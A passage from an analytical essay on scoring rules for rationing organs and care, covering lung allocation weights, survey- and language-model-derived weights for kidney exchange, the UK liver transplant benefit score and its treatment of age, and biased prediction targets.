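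| Post-transplant outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.81 | 11.81 |
| Candidate biology | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.25 | 2.83 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | 34.0 | 32.75 | 33.2 | 34.3 |

P would be offered the lungs under the old weights, and Q under the new ones. The order changes once the weight on placement passes about 12.7%. This example keeps the ratings fixed to isolate the effect of the weights. In reality, OPTN also replaced its two distance scales with a single new one, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, so both patients' placement ratings would probably change too.

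Each of the other weights fell by only 5.6%, but the weight on placement relative to waiting-list survival rose by 59%. Under the old weights, going from the bottom to the top of the placement scale was worth as much as 0.4 of the waiting-list survival scale, and it is now worth 0.64.

Shrinking everything else in proportion cut the maximum for blood type from 5 points to 4.72, two years after OPTN had raised type O patients to that maximum to repair a harm. The method looks neutral because it keeps the ratios between the other attributes the same, but the five points could have come from elsewhere. In the 2022 simulations, they came entirely from the two survival terms. Sinha, who wants the change reversed, suggested taking them from children if the Board keeps the 15% weight, since children would still have a very large advantage with 15 points instead of 20. Q would still beat P under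 that version, by 35.75 to 35, but a slightly more urgent P would win. Adding a priority means some patients lose relative priority, and a proportional cut spreads that loss without anyone having to say who should bear it.

### When the right weight depends on scarcity

The lung weights stay the same however many lungs are available, but doctors often think priorities should change in a severe shortage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but New York's 2015 guidelines for rationing ventilators in a flu pandemic aimed to save the most lives. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) studies scoring rules that make this shift automatically.

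An objective that switches between maximising average survival in a crisis and helping the worst-off patient in normal times can contradict itself. Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of survival and another has 50%, and a single ventilator would double either chance. A crisis means welfare below 40%, with welfare measured by whichever principle is in use. Under the crisis rule, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 55%, so there is no crisis. Under the normal rule, the weaker patient gets it and the worst-off patient's chance of survival is 20%, so there is a crisis.

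Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the weight and the level of welfare agree. In their simplest version, the weight on the worst-off patient equals the level of welfare itself:

welfare = (1 − welfare) × average survival + welfare × lowest survival

Solving for welfare gives:

welfare = average survival ÷ (1 + average survival − lowest survival)

The same survival chances as before can be applied to a group of 100 patients, 18 of them vulnerable and 82 stronger. A ventilator raises a vulnerable patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and a stronger patient's from 50% to 100%.

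| Ventilators | Who comes first | Average survival | Lowest survival | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Vulnerable patients | 65.6% | 20% | 0.451 |
| 60 | Stronger patients | 72.8% | 10% | 0.447 |
| 20 | Vulnerable patients | 45.6% | 20% | 0.363 |
| 20 | Stronger patients | 52.8% | 10% | 0.370 |

The rule puts vulnerable patients first when there are 60 ventilators and stronger patients first when there are 20. In both cases, putting the vulnerable first saves 7.2 fewer lives in expectation but raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 20%. Because the trade-off is the same, any fixed weight on the worst-off above about 0.42 favours the vulnerable in both cases, and any lower weight favours the stronger patients in both. A fixed weight therefore cannot reproduce the practice of changing priorities in a crisis.

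The general result rests on a condition called increasing inequality aversion, which requires a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one to keep that preference when everyone's welfare in both outcomes shrinks by the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues prove that a ranking meets this condition, along with four more standard ones, exactly when it belongs to a family of rules that give more priority to the worst-off as welfare rises. The Atkinson formula with a fixed ε can't increase priority in this way, because multiplying everyone's health by the same number never changes its rankings.

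The theorem doesn't show that priorities ought to shift in this direction. Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite family, which gives the worst-off more priority when times are bad. They suggest it could fit vaccination, where a government might protect the most vulnerable early in a pandemic and prioritize efficiency once immunity is high. The simple ventilator formula is also harsh when there are only ten ventilators. At least eight vulnerable patients would go without, so the lowest chance of survival would stay at 10% whoever had priority, and helping the other ten would not raise the score.

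A designer who lets the weight vary must also decide whose welfare determines it. If each hospital used its own figures, a hospital with 60 ventilators would treat a vulnerable patient whom another across town, with 20, would turn away. A regional figure would give both hospitals the same rule, but it would be accurate only if they could share ventilators or transfer patients.

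## Taking weights from people's judgements and from language models

Every score in the last section needed weights. OPTN got some of its lung weights by asking people involved in transplantation to compare attributes, and Hayes and colleagues estimated severity weights from a public survey. Computer scientists have taken the idea further by showing people pairs of patients, asking which one should get the organ, and calculating the weights that best explain the answers. Respondents never have to say how many years of waiting are worth a year of life. Recently, researchers have put the same questions to large language models and got rather different answers from people's.

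### From choices to weights

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every patient has a score, p, and the chance that someone picks patient i over patient j is:

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients. Out of 100 people, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is set to 1, the best-fitting scores for b and c are 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. The fit is close but not exact because only two scores can be adjusted to match three results.

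Separate scores say nothing about a patient nobody asked about. Analysts therefore often make the logarithm of the score a weighted sum of the patient's attributes, which gives:

ln(share choosing i ÷ share choosing j) = (weight 1 × difference in attribute 1) + (weight 2 × difference in attribute 2) + …

Suppose two patients are alike except that one would gain ten more years of life, and 73% of people choose that patient (all numbers are invented). The natural logarithm of 73 ÷ 27 is about 1, so each year of life is worth 0.1 points. If 56% choose a patient who has waited five years longer, the logarithm of 56 ÷ 44 is about 0.24, so each year of waiting is worth roughly 0.05 points. One year of life therefore counts as much as about two years of waiting.

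Now patient X would gain 15 years and has waited two, while Y would gain ten and has waited nine. X scores 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 and Y scores 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45. A program that ranks by score gives the kidney to X every time, although the model predicts that only 54% of people would choose X. A lottery that gave X a 54% chance would preserve that split.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. Finding the best set of swaps is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the UK and the Netherlands use software.

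Different sets of swaps can often produce the largest possible number of transplants. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first patient, and the standard program picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues surveyed the public in 2016 and 2017 and tried using people's judgements to break such ties. They meant this as a proof of concept and didn't recommend their weights for real patients.

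The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions for and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three attributes.

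Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. From their answers, the Bradley-Terry model produced these scores:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
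| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The first score in this table is more than four times the second, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. It doesn't mean that saving the first patient matters four times as much. A program that added up the scores would misuse them by treating one patient from the first row in preference to four from the second, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1.

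Freedman and colleagues prevented this by having their program first find the largest number of transplants possible that day. From the sets of swaps that reach this number, the program then picks the one with the highest total score. The weights can therefore change who gets a kidney that day but can't reduce how many people do.

They compared this program with the standard one in 20 five-year simulations. Both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard program matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched patients from the top row nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row.

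Almost all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Everyone else had a good chance of a match under either program. Calling the weights "tie-breaking" understates their importance, because an older heavy drinker with type O blood would be much less likely to be matched.

The simulated matches were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. Individual ties could still be decided differently. For example, one patient from the top row plus one from the bottom beats two from the second row by 1.003 to 0.472 on the original scores, but loses by 1.993 to 1.998 on the evenly spaced ones. Such cases were apparently too rare to affect the totals. A rough ranking may therefore be enough for tie-breaking, and it is easier to get from people than precise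 weights. It would not be enough for a score like the one for lungs, where a few points on one attribute can reverse the order of two patients.

### Changed answers and coin flips

Taking weights from people's judgements assumes that they would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by questioning the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

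Three of the six pairs were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, a patient who would gain 25 years competed with one who would gain 20 but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. The second patient was also overweight and had fewer elderly dependants. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient.

In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to analyse. They almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs, but on the hard ones they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that broke their pattern (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). They mostly wavered when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores.

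People's weights also changed between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, only somewhat more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from having so few answers per session, since even an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 89%.

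I expect this to matter less for a rule based on thousands of people than for a system modelled on one surgeon or a small panel. Changes of mind may cancel out across a large group, though the study didn't test that.

People are also sometimes undecided, and most surveys give them no way to say so. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people the option of flipping a coin between two kidney patients and made another 60 choose one. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers.

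The way a survey handles hesitation changes the weights it produces. Among people who had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. Among those who could flip a coin, that patient got 89% when analysts left out the coin flips and 77% when they split them equally between the patients. Neither figure matches the 83%, so analysts can't treat a coin flip as simply meaning "no preference".

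Letting people decline to choose sometimes changes their answers a lot. McElfresh and colleagues consistently found that people who had to choose would overwhelmingly give the kidney to someone who has three drinks a week over an identical patient who has four. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Suppose 90% of the people who had to choose picked the lighter drinker. The natural logarithm of 90 ÷ 10 is about 2.2, so in the invented example above, one weekly drink would count as much as 22 years of life. Yet the respondents may have thought the drink barely mattered and used it only because the patients were otherwise identical. A trivial difference that everybody notices can therefore get as large a weight in the Bradley-Terry model as an important one.

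In a second, larger study, McElfresh and colleagues looked at why people hesitate. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, 29 best fitted a model in which people flip when two patients seem about equal. Another 22 best fitted one in which people refuse to choose when both patients seem very deserving. A weighted sum can imitate the first group by using a lottery when two scores are close, but it can't imitate the second, because it compares patients only by the difference between their scores, which stays the same if both claims grow stronger by the same amount. The researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit these models, so I wouldn't put much trust in any one person's grouping, but the ordinary model of choice was the best fit for just five people.

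### What language models choose

A designer who finds surveys slow and people inconsistent might ask a language model for weights instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 14 dilemmas that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people, posing them 60 times to each model. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Nine of the dilemmas varied one attribute at a time, and the other five set attributes against each other.

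People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers. For the eight models in the published table, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure how varied the answers were, and it is a little unfair to compare one model's repeated answers with those of many different people. One person who answered 60 times would also look fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise on many cases, so the variation in that model's answers is what matters in practice. I think that's right, because patients whose doctors now hold different views would all be subject to the same view.

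The models also ranked attributes differently from people. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 28 comparisons from the kidney exchange study and found that every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. For the patients in between, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever else differed, whereas people made trade-offs between attributes. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred those with more.

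Most models often chose the same patient as the minority on the pairs that had divided Boerstler's respondents. They gave more weight to years gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. They also rarely chose to flip a coin when that option was available. Rewording the option, for example as "both patients are too similar", made little difference overall.

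Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They used 3,960 answers from 132 people and tested four models on other answers from the same people. Qwen 3 14B did best:

| Share of people's answers predicted correctly | Forced choice | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
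| Decision tree trained on the same answers | 77.6% | 64.4% |

After fine-tuning, the models favoured lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants about as often as people did. They also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were for pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the pairs where the person had flipped a coin. I would show a hospital the last row of the table, where a decision tree predicted people's answers about as well as the best language model. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read.

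Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presented these results as a disagreement between AI and human doctors. The university's own account, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), describes the people as research participants and specifies no medical training. The study can't show whether transplant surgeons would agree with the public or with the models.

### Newer models and blame

Developers have since replaced the models in that study. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though several of these also have newer versions. They ran seven of the 12 both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

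In one scenario, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. That patient has stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects after a transplant as the other. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and 3.2% gave it to the other. The models chose to allocate the kidney at random in 82.6% of their answers. They also rated it more unfair to choose by past behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

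The results only partly support Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that models judge responsibility much as people do and then refuse to act on it. Models and people gave almost identical ratings of patients' responsibility for the habit itself. But in the scenarios with the kidney decision, models rated the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.9 out of 7, while people rated it at 5.2. Most of this difference comes from cases where the patient had no way of knowing the risk, which mattered a great deal to the models and very little to people. Where the patient had known, the models' rating rose to 5.1, yet they still gave the kidney to the other patient only 24% of the time. So the models usually didn't act on their judgement of responsibility when patients knew the risk, but in the other cases they blamed patients less to begin with.

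The result also depends on what else the researchers asked. When they posed the kidney question about the same patients but without the questions about responsibility and earlier scenarios, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. A designer who took weights from a model would have to justify choosing one way of asking over another.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models hardly ever flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the wording was responsible, but five of the models still chose "flip a coin" 74% of the time. Their explanation is that the patients in the earlier study differed in age, health or family, which gave the models an acceptable reason to choose, whereas here the patients differed only in past behaviour. That is plausible, but the studies also tested different generations of models.

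Drinking determined the choice for some of the older models but had little influence on most of the newer ones once the researchers had ruled out any effect on recovery. Perhaps models, and people too, partly treat drinking as a sign that the transplant will fail. If so, a designer who takes a weight for drinking from a survey and adds it to a score that already includes expected survival will count that risk twice.

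### Whose judgements should count

Even a survey that avoided all these technical problems might produce weights that reflect prejudice. Freedman and colleagues accept that people show racial and gender bias that they would themselves reject, so they left race out of their patient descriptions. They add that subtler bias can still get in through other attributes.

Their first survey shows that popular approval is a weak protection. They would consider any attribute that more people wanted to include than exclude. Criminal record passed that test by nine mentions to four and contribution to society by seven to three, and both dropped out only because other attributes were more popular. Contribution to society is close to what the Seattle dialysis committees used in the 1960s, and few people now defend the results.

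Even without prejudice, the weights may only average people's views, producing a ranking that no respondent endorsed. If half the public cares only about age and the other half only about drinking, the pooled weights will favour a middle-aged moderate drinker whom neither half would have put first, though that may be a decent compromise.

The usual reply is that experts have no better claim to set the weights. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees in real kidney exchanges often set them in an opaque and ad hoc way. A surgeon knows more than the public about how long a kidney will last, but doesn't learn from medical training how much it should count that a patient has small children.

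I think the reply works as an argument against experts but does little to support surveys. The 289 people who ranked the kidney patients were paid a dollar each and took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice. They gave no reasons, and no patient could appeal to them. NICE's public dialogue on severity suggests that people can become more cautious once they learn what other patients would lose, which they can't learn from a quick comparison of two patients. A survey is evidence of what the public thinks, but the authority to act on it has to come from a body that publishes its weights and can be removed because of them.

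Such a body could use people's judgements to find out which attributes the public would never accept, and to break ties it would otherwise have to break arbitrarily. It should exclude some attributes even if they are popular, and explain any large difference between its weights and the public's. A language model has no mandate either, and the weights it produces can change with the next version.

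Fine-tuning a model on public choices doesn't avoid the objection either. In the August study, about two-thirds of people would have passed over a patient because of a habit that no longer affected the outcome. A model trained to match their choices would learn to do the same, and its developers could truthfully report that it had become better aligned with human values.

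## Predicting need and benefit

Surveys can help determine how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting, but a model has to predict how many years a particular patient would gain from a particular organ, using the records of earlier patients. That prediction can change which principle the system follows.

This happened in the UK's liver scheme. Until 2018 each liver went first to the local transplant centre, which usually chose its sickest patient. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered for a national scheme: need (the sickest first), utility (those likely to live longest with a new liver) and benefit (those who would gain the most extra life). In 2014 a working group recommended benefit, which combines the other two.

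### Two survival curves

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain how they built two models from national registry data. One predicts survival on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. Each model starts from a baseline curve, which shows the share of patients still alive as time passes, and raises or lowers it to fit the individual. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs about the patient, including age, blood tests and type of disease, and six about the donor. The score is a subtraction:

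Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both counts stop after five years. On a graph, the score is the area between the two survival curves up to that point. Suppose a patient's average chance of being alive without a transplant is 60% during the first year, then 35%, 20%, 12% and 8% in the next four. These add up to 1.35 years. With the offered liver, the chances are 93%, 90%, 87%, 85% and 83%, which add up to 4.38 years. The benefit is the difference, 3.03 years, or about 1,107 days.

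Allen and colleagues tested three ways of ranking patients, using patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They ranked patients by predicted survival on the waiting list, by predicted survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They chose the difference, based on deaths on the list and total years lived.

The score covers most adults waiting for a liver donated after brain death. Because it is based on predicted survival, it would give little priority to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can severely reduce quality of life even when they are not soon fatal. For each liver that reaches these adults, the program therefore makes a random draw, with a 10% chance of offering the liver to a separate list of patients with variant syndromes, ordered by waiting time. The 10% reflects these patients' share of new registrations.

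### Equal illness, unequal scores

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups raised concerns about how the score treats age. They cited a modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024), who calculated scores from synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. Two age groups in the study were equally ill according to UKELD, the UK's blood-test score for the severity of liver disease, but had very different benefit scores.

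| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores don't exactly equal the differences between the rows above because all these figures are medians.)

Nearly all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. The age groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant, but by only 26 days after one. Predicted survival after a transplant also varies little within each group, where the middle half of patients fall within a 90-day range. As in the lung score, a term that barely varies has little influence on the ranking. The scheme was designed to balance need and utility, but it ranks these patients mainly by need.

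Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes, which rank patients by versions of a severity score called MELD, favoured neither age group.

The UK score may still be right. An older person may die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results, and a severity score that ignores age would miss that. The dispute is partly about whether the threefold difference in predicted survival is real.

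### The five-year limit

Because the count stops at five years (1,826 days), a younger patient who would survive 861 days without a transplant can gain at most 1,826 − 861 = 965 days, however long they live after surgery. That is below the older group's median score of 1,317.

Two hypothetical patients illustrate what the limit leaves out. The younger one would live three years without a transplant and 25 with one. The older one would live nine months without a transplant and 12 years with one.

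| Years counted | Gain for the younger patient | Gain for the older patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4.25 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 9.25 years |
| 15 | 12 years | 11.25 years |
| 30 | 22 years | 11.25 years |

The older patient comes first at any horizon from nine months to 14.25 years, and the younger one comes first beyond that. Choosing a five-year horizon is the same kind of decision as choosing a discount rate, but with a horizon, a day just before the limit counts in full and a day just after it counts for nothing. NICE's usual discount rate of 3.5%, applied to the whole of both lives, would put the younger patient first, with about 14 discounted years against nine for the older patient.

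According to PSC Support, the scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The choice was statistically reasonable, but it gave lower priority to people with more years ahead of them. The patient groups want the NHS to use the data it now has to count more of those years.

A longer horizon wouldn't necessarily put the young first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared the survival of people who had transplants with that of people who didn't, over a much longer period. The estimated gain was 4.9 years at ages 18–29, 6.4 at 30–49, 6.3 at 50–69 and 3.7 at 70 or over. These figures support neither the UK score's large preference for older patients nor a simple youngest-first rule. Longer predictions are also less certain. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* cites uncertainty about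 survival as one reason most countries have relied on urgency to rank liver patients.

### Fewer deaths and longer waits

The best defence of the scheme is Allen and colleagues' report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. Attia and colleagues also acknowledge that death rates became equal across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients.

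NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows adults who joined the non-emergency list. The deaths in this table include removals from the list because the patient's condition worsened.

| Year of joining | Transplanted within a year | Died or removed within a year | Died or removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
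| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | – |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year only) |

The best results came in the two years that Allen and colleagues studied. After the pandemic, deaths and removals within a year stayed slightly below the old level even though fewer people got a transplant, which suggests that the scheme still directs livers to people at high risk. But the two-year figures have returned to roughly the old range. A comparison over time also can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of national sharing, the pandemic or changes in who joins the list.

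Counting deaths leaves out what happens to people who survive a long wait. In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. One patient quoted by the groups waited more than three years and became too ill to work or see friends. Another had secretly planned suicide. The score gives no weight to quality of life, so the objective does not penalize such a wait as long as the patient stays alive.

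### Cost as a proxy for need

Webb (2025), in *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, identifies four choices in designing a prediction model that raise questions of distributive justice: the target variable (the quantity to predict), the inputs, whose records to use, and the setting in which people will use the result.

The best-known failure came from the choice of target variable. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Race was not an input, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.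 At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will receive $8,000 of care next year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, will receive $6,000. A program that ranks people by predicted cost will place the second person lower even if both predictions are perfect, and so offer less help to the person who already has trouble getting care.

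The program's developer confirmed the finding on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which cut the measured bias by 84% in their tests. In 2024 the American government adopted a rule requiring health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination from such tools. The organisations could still decide what the tools should predict.

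Accurately predicting who will become ill may not identify who would benefit from care. A monitored bed might cut one patient's risk of deterioration from 90% to 85% and another's from 40% to 15%. Ranking by risk gives the bed to the first patient, whose risk falls by five percentage points, instead of the second, whose risk would fall by 25. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. With equally accurate predictions, ranking by severity-weighted risk reduction produced 18–25% more measured benefit than using a risk threshold. The size of this advantage proves little about real hospitals, because the patients were artificial and Ferzana measured benefit by roughly the quantity that the better-performing method maximised.

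### Whether age should be an input

Replacing benefit with need wouldn't be enough to help younger liver patients, because the waiting-list model would still predict 263 days for the typical older patient and 861 for the typical younger one. The model would also have to treat age differently.

An official review of the scheme recommended doing both, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft. It proposed a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors alongside UKELD, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also called for an appeals process and a tool for calculating patients' scores. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, which scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood, so its members would probably gain from these changes. But if older patients die sooner than younger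 ones at the same UKELD, ignoring age would mean more deaths among older patients.

In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's baseline curves and the effect of each input. In May 2023, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without liver cancer, although that input had been statistically significant. An input can improve predictions and still be a poor basis for priority. Admission, for example, is partly a doctor's decision, so a centre could change a patient's score by admitting them.

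The organisation also adjusted the score after finding an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked. PSC Support later complained that other agreed changes had waited more than five years, and said that a redesigned scheme would need suitable computer systems. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

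### Records shaped by earlier doctors

The waiting-list model is supposed to predict what would happen to a patient without a transplant. But doctors had been giving transplants to the patients who seemed sickest, and nobody can observe how long those patients would have lived without one. The patients who stayed on the list were more often those who doctors thought could wait.

Suppose a younger and an older group each have 50 frail patients and 50 stronger ones. All the patients have the same blood results, and their records don't mention frailty. Without a transplant, 60% of the frail patients and 10% of the stronger ones would die within a year, so the true average risk in each group is 35%. Doctors notice the frailty and immediately give transplants to 40 of the frail younger patients but only 10 of the frail older ones.

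| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients left on the list | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger patients left on the list | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths within a year | 11 | 29 |
| Death rate in the records | 18% | 32% |
| True risk without a transplant | 35% | 35% |

A model fitted to these records would estimate nearly twice the risk for older patients, and a program using it would prioritise them even over equally frail younger patients.

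Analysts can correct for this if they know why doctors chose some patients. If frailty is recorded, they could count each of the ten remaining frail younger patients five times to represent the original 50. That gives 30 expected deaths among the frail and five among the others, which restores the true 35%. The method fails if the reason for treatment isn't recorded, or if doctors transplanted every frail patient, leaving none to count.

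This example doesn't show that the UK model has the same error. Attia and colleagues say only that biases in the waiting-list data might limit its accuracy. Higher death rates among older patients before 2018 wouldn't show whether the model has the error either, since in the example more older patients die on the list because they get fewer transplants.

Past choices can also distort predicted survival after surgery. Surgeons are likely to accept only unusually fit older patients, which may be why the model predicts slightly longer survival for them than for younger people. Since 2018 the score has influenced who stays on the list, so newer records may reflect its effects as well as doctors' earlier preferences.

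### How hospitals use the score

The score determines who gets an offer, but surgeons decide whether to accept it, so a high predicted benefit doesn't help a patient whose surgeon keeps judging the livers unsuitable. In the first 90 months of the list ranked by the score, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 4,419 livers reached it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, centres accepted and transplanted 2,389 livers for patients named from that list. Across the scheme, patients who received named offers had a median of two, but one patient had 34.

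Local doctors can also partly offset the score, because they choose who gets livers from donors declared dead after their heart stopped. The national ranking doesn't cover these livers. PSC Support calls this local choice a lifeline for some of its patients and wants it to continue until a revised scheme is shown to be fair. An analyst who looked only at the algorithm's offers could therefore misjudge how the whole system treats younger people.

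Even a well-designed model needs current data. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that centres must send regular updates so that the program can rank patients correctly. If a centre is late in reporting that a patient has deteriorated, the program will underestimate that patient's need.

### Small errors near the cut-off

The program calculates each score to five decimal places of a day, which is less than one second of predicted life, though the predictions are much less precise than that. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first.

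Suppose one patient would truly gain 1,310 days and another 1,300, and each prediction is typically off by about 100 days. If the errors are random and independent, the program will put the wrong patient first about 47% of the time. If the true gap were 300 days, it would do so less than 2% of the time. An error therefore matters most to patients close to the cut-off, where it can decide who gets the liver. It matters less to the total days gained, because choosing the wrong patient in the close case loses only ten days. The program would lose 4.7 days on average in that case, compared with five if it chose at random.

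A consistent bias is worse. If the model also underestimates the first patient's benefit by 50 days because of their age, it will rank them second about 61% of the time, although they would gain more. Their age and much of the prediction error stay the same from one liver to the next, so they may narrowly miss one after another. Drawing lots among patients whose scores are too close to distinguish would reduce predicted benefit only slightly, and would stop the same small error from deciding every close case.

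## Rewards for systems that allocate repeatedly

A liver patient who narrowly misses one offer is still on the list for the next, perhaps in worse health. The scores described so far rank waiting patients afresh for each organ. Reinforcement learning trains a program to account for later decisions when making each choice. Researchers have tested it for rationing care, mostly in simulations.

### Today's choice and tomorrow's queue

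The state is everything the program can take into account when it decides, such as each patient's condition and which beds are free. The action is what it does, such as giving someone a bed. The reward is a number that follows each action, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually after discounting later rewards:

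total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1.

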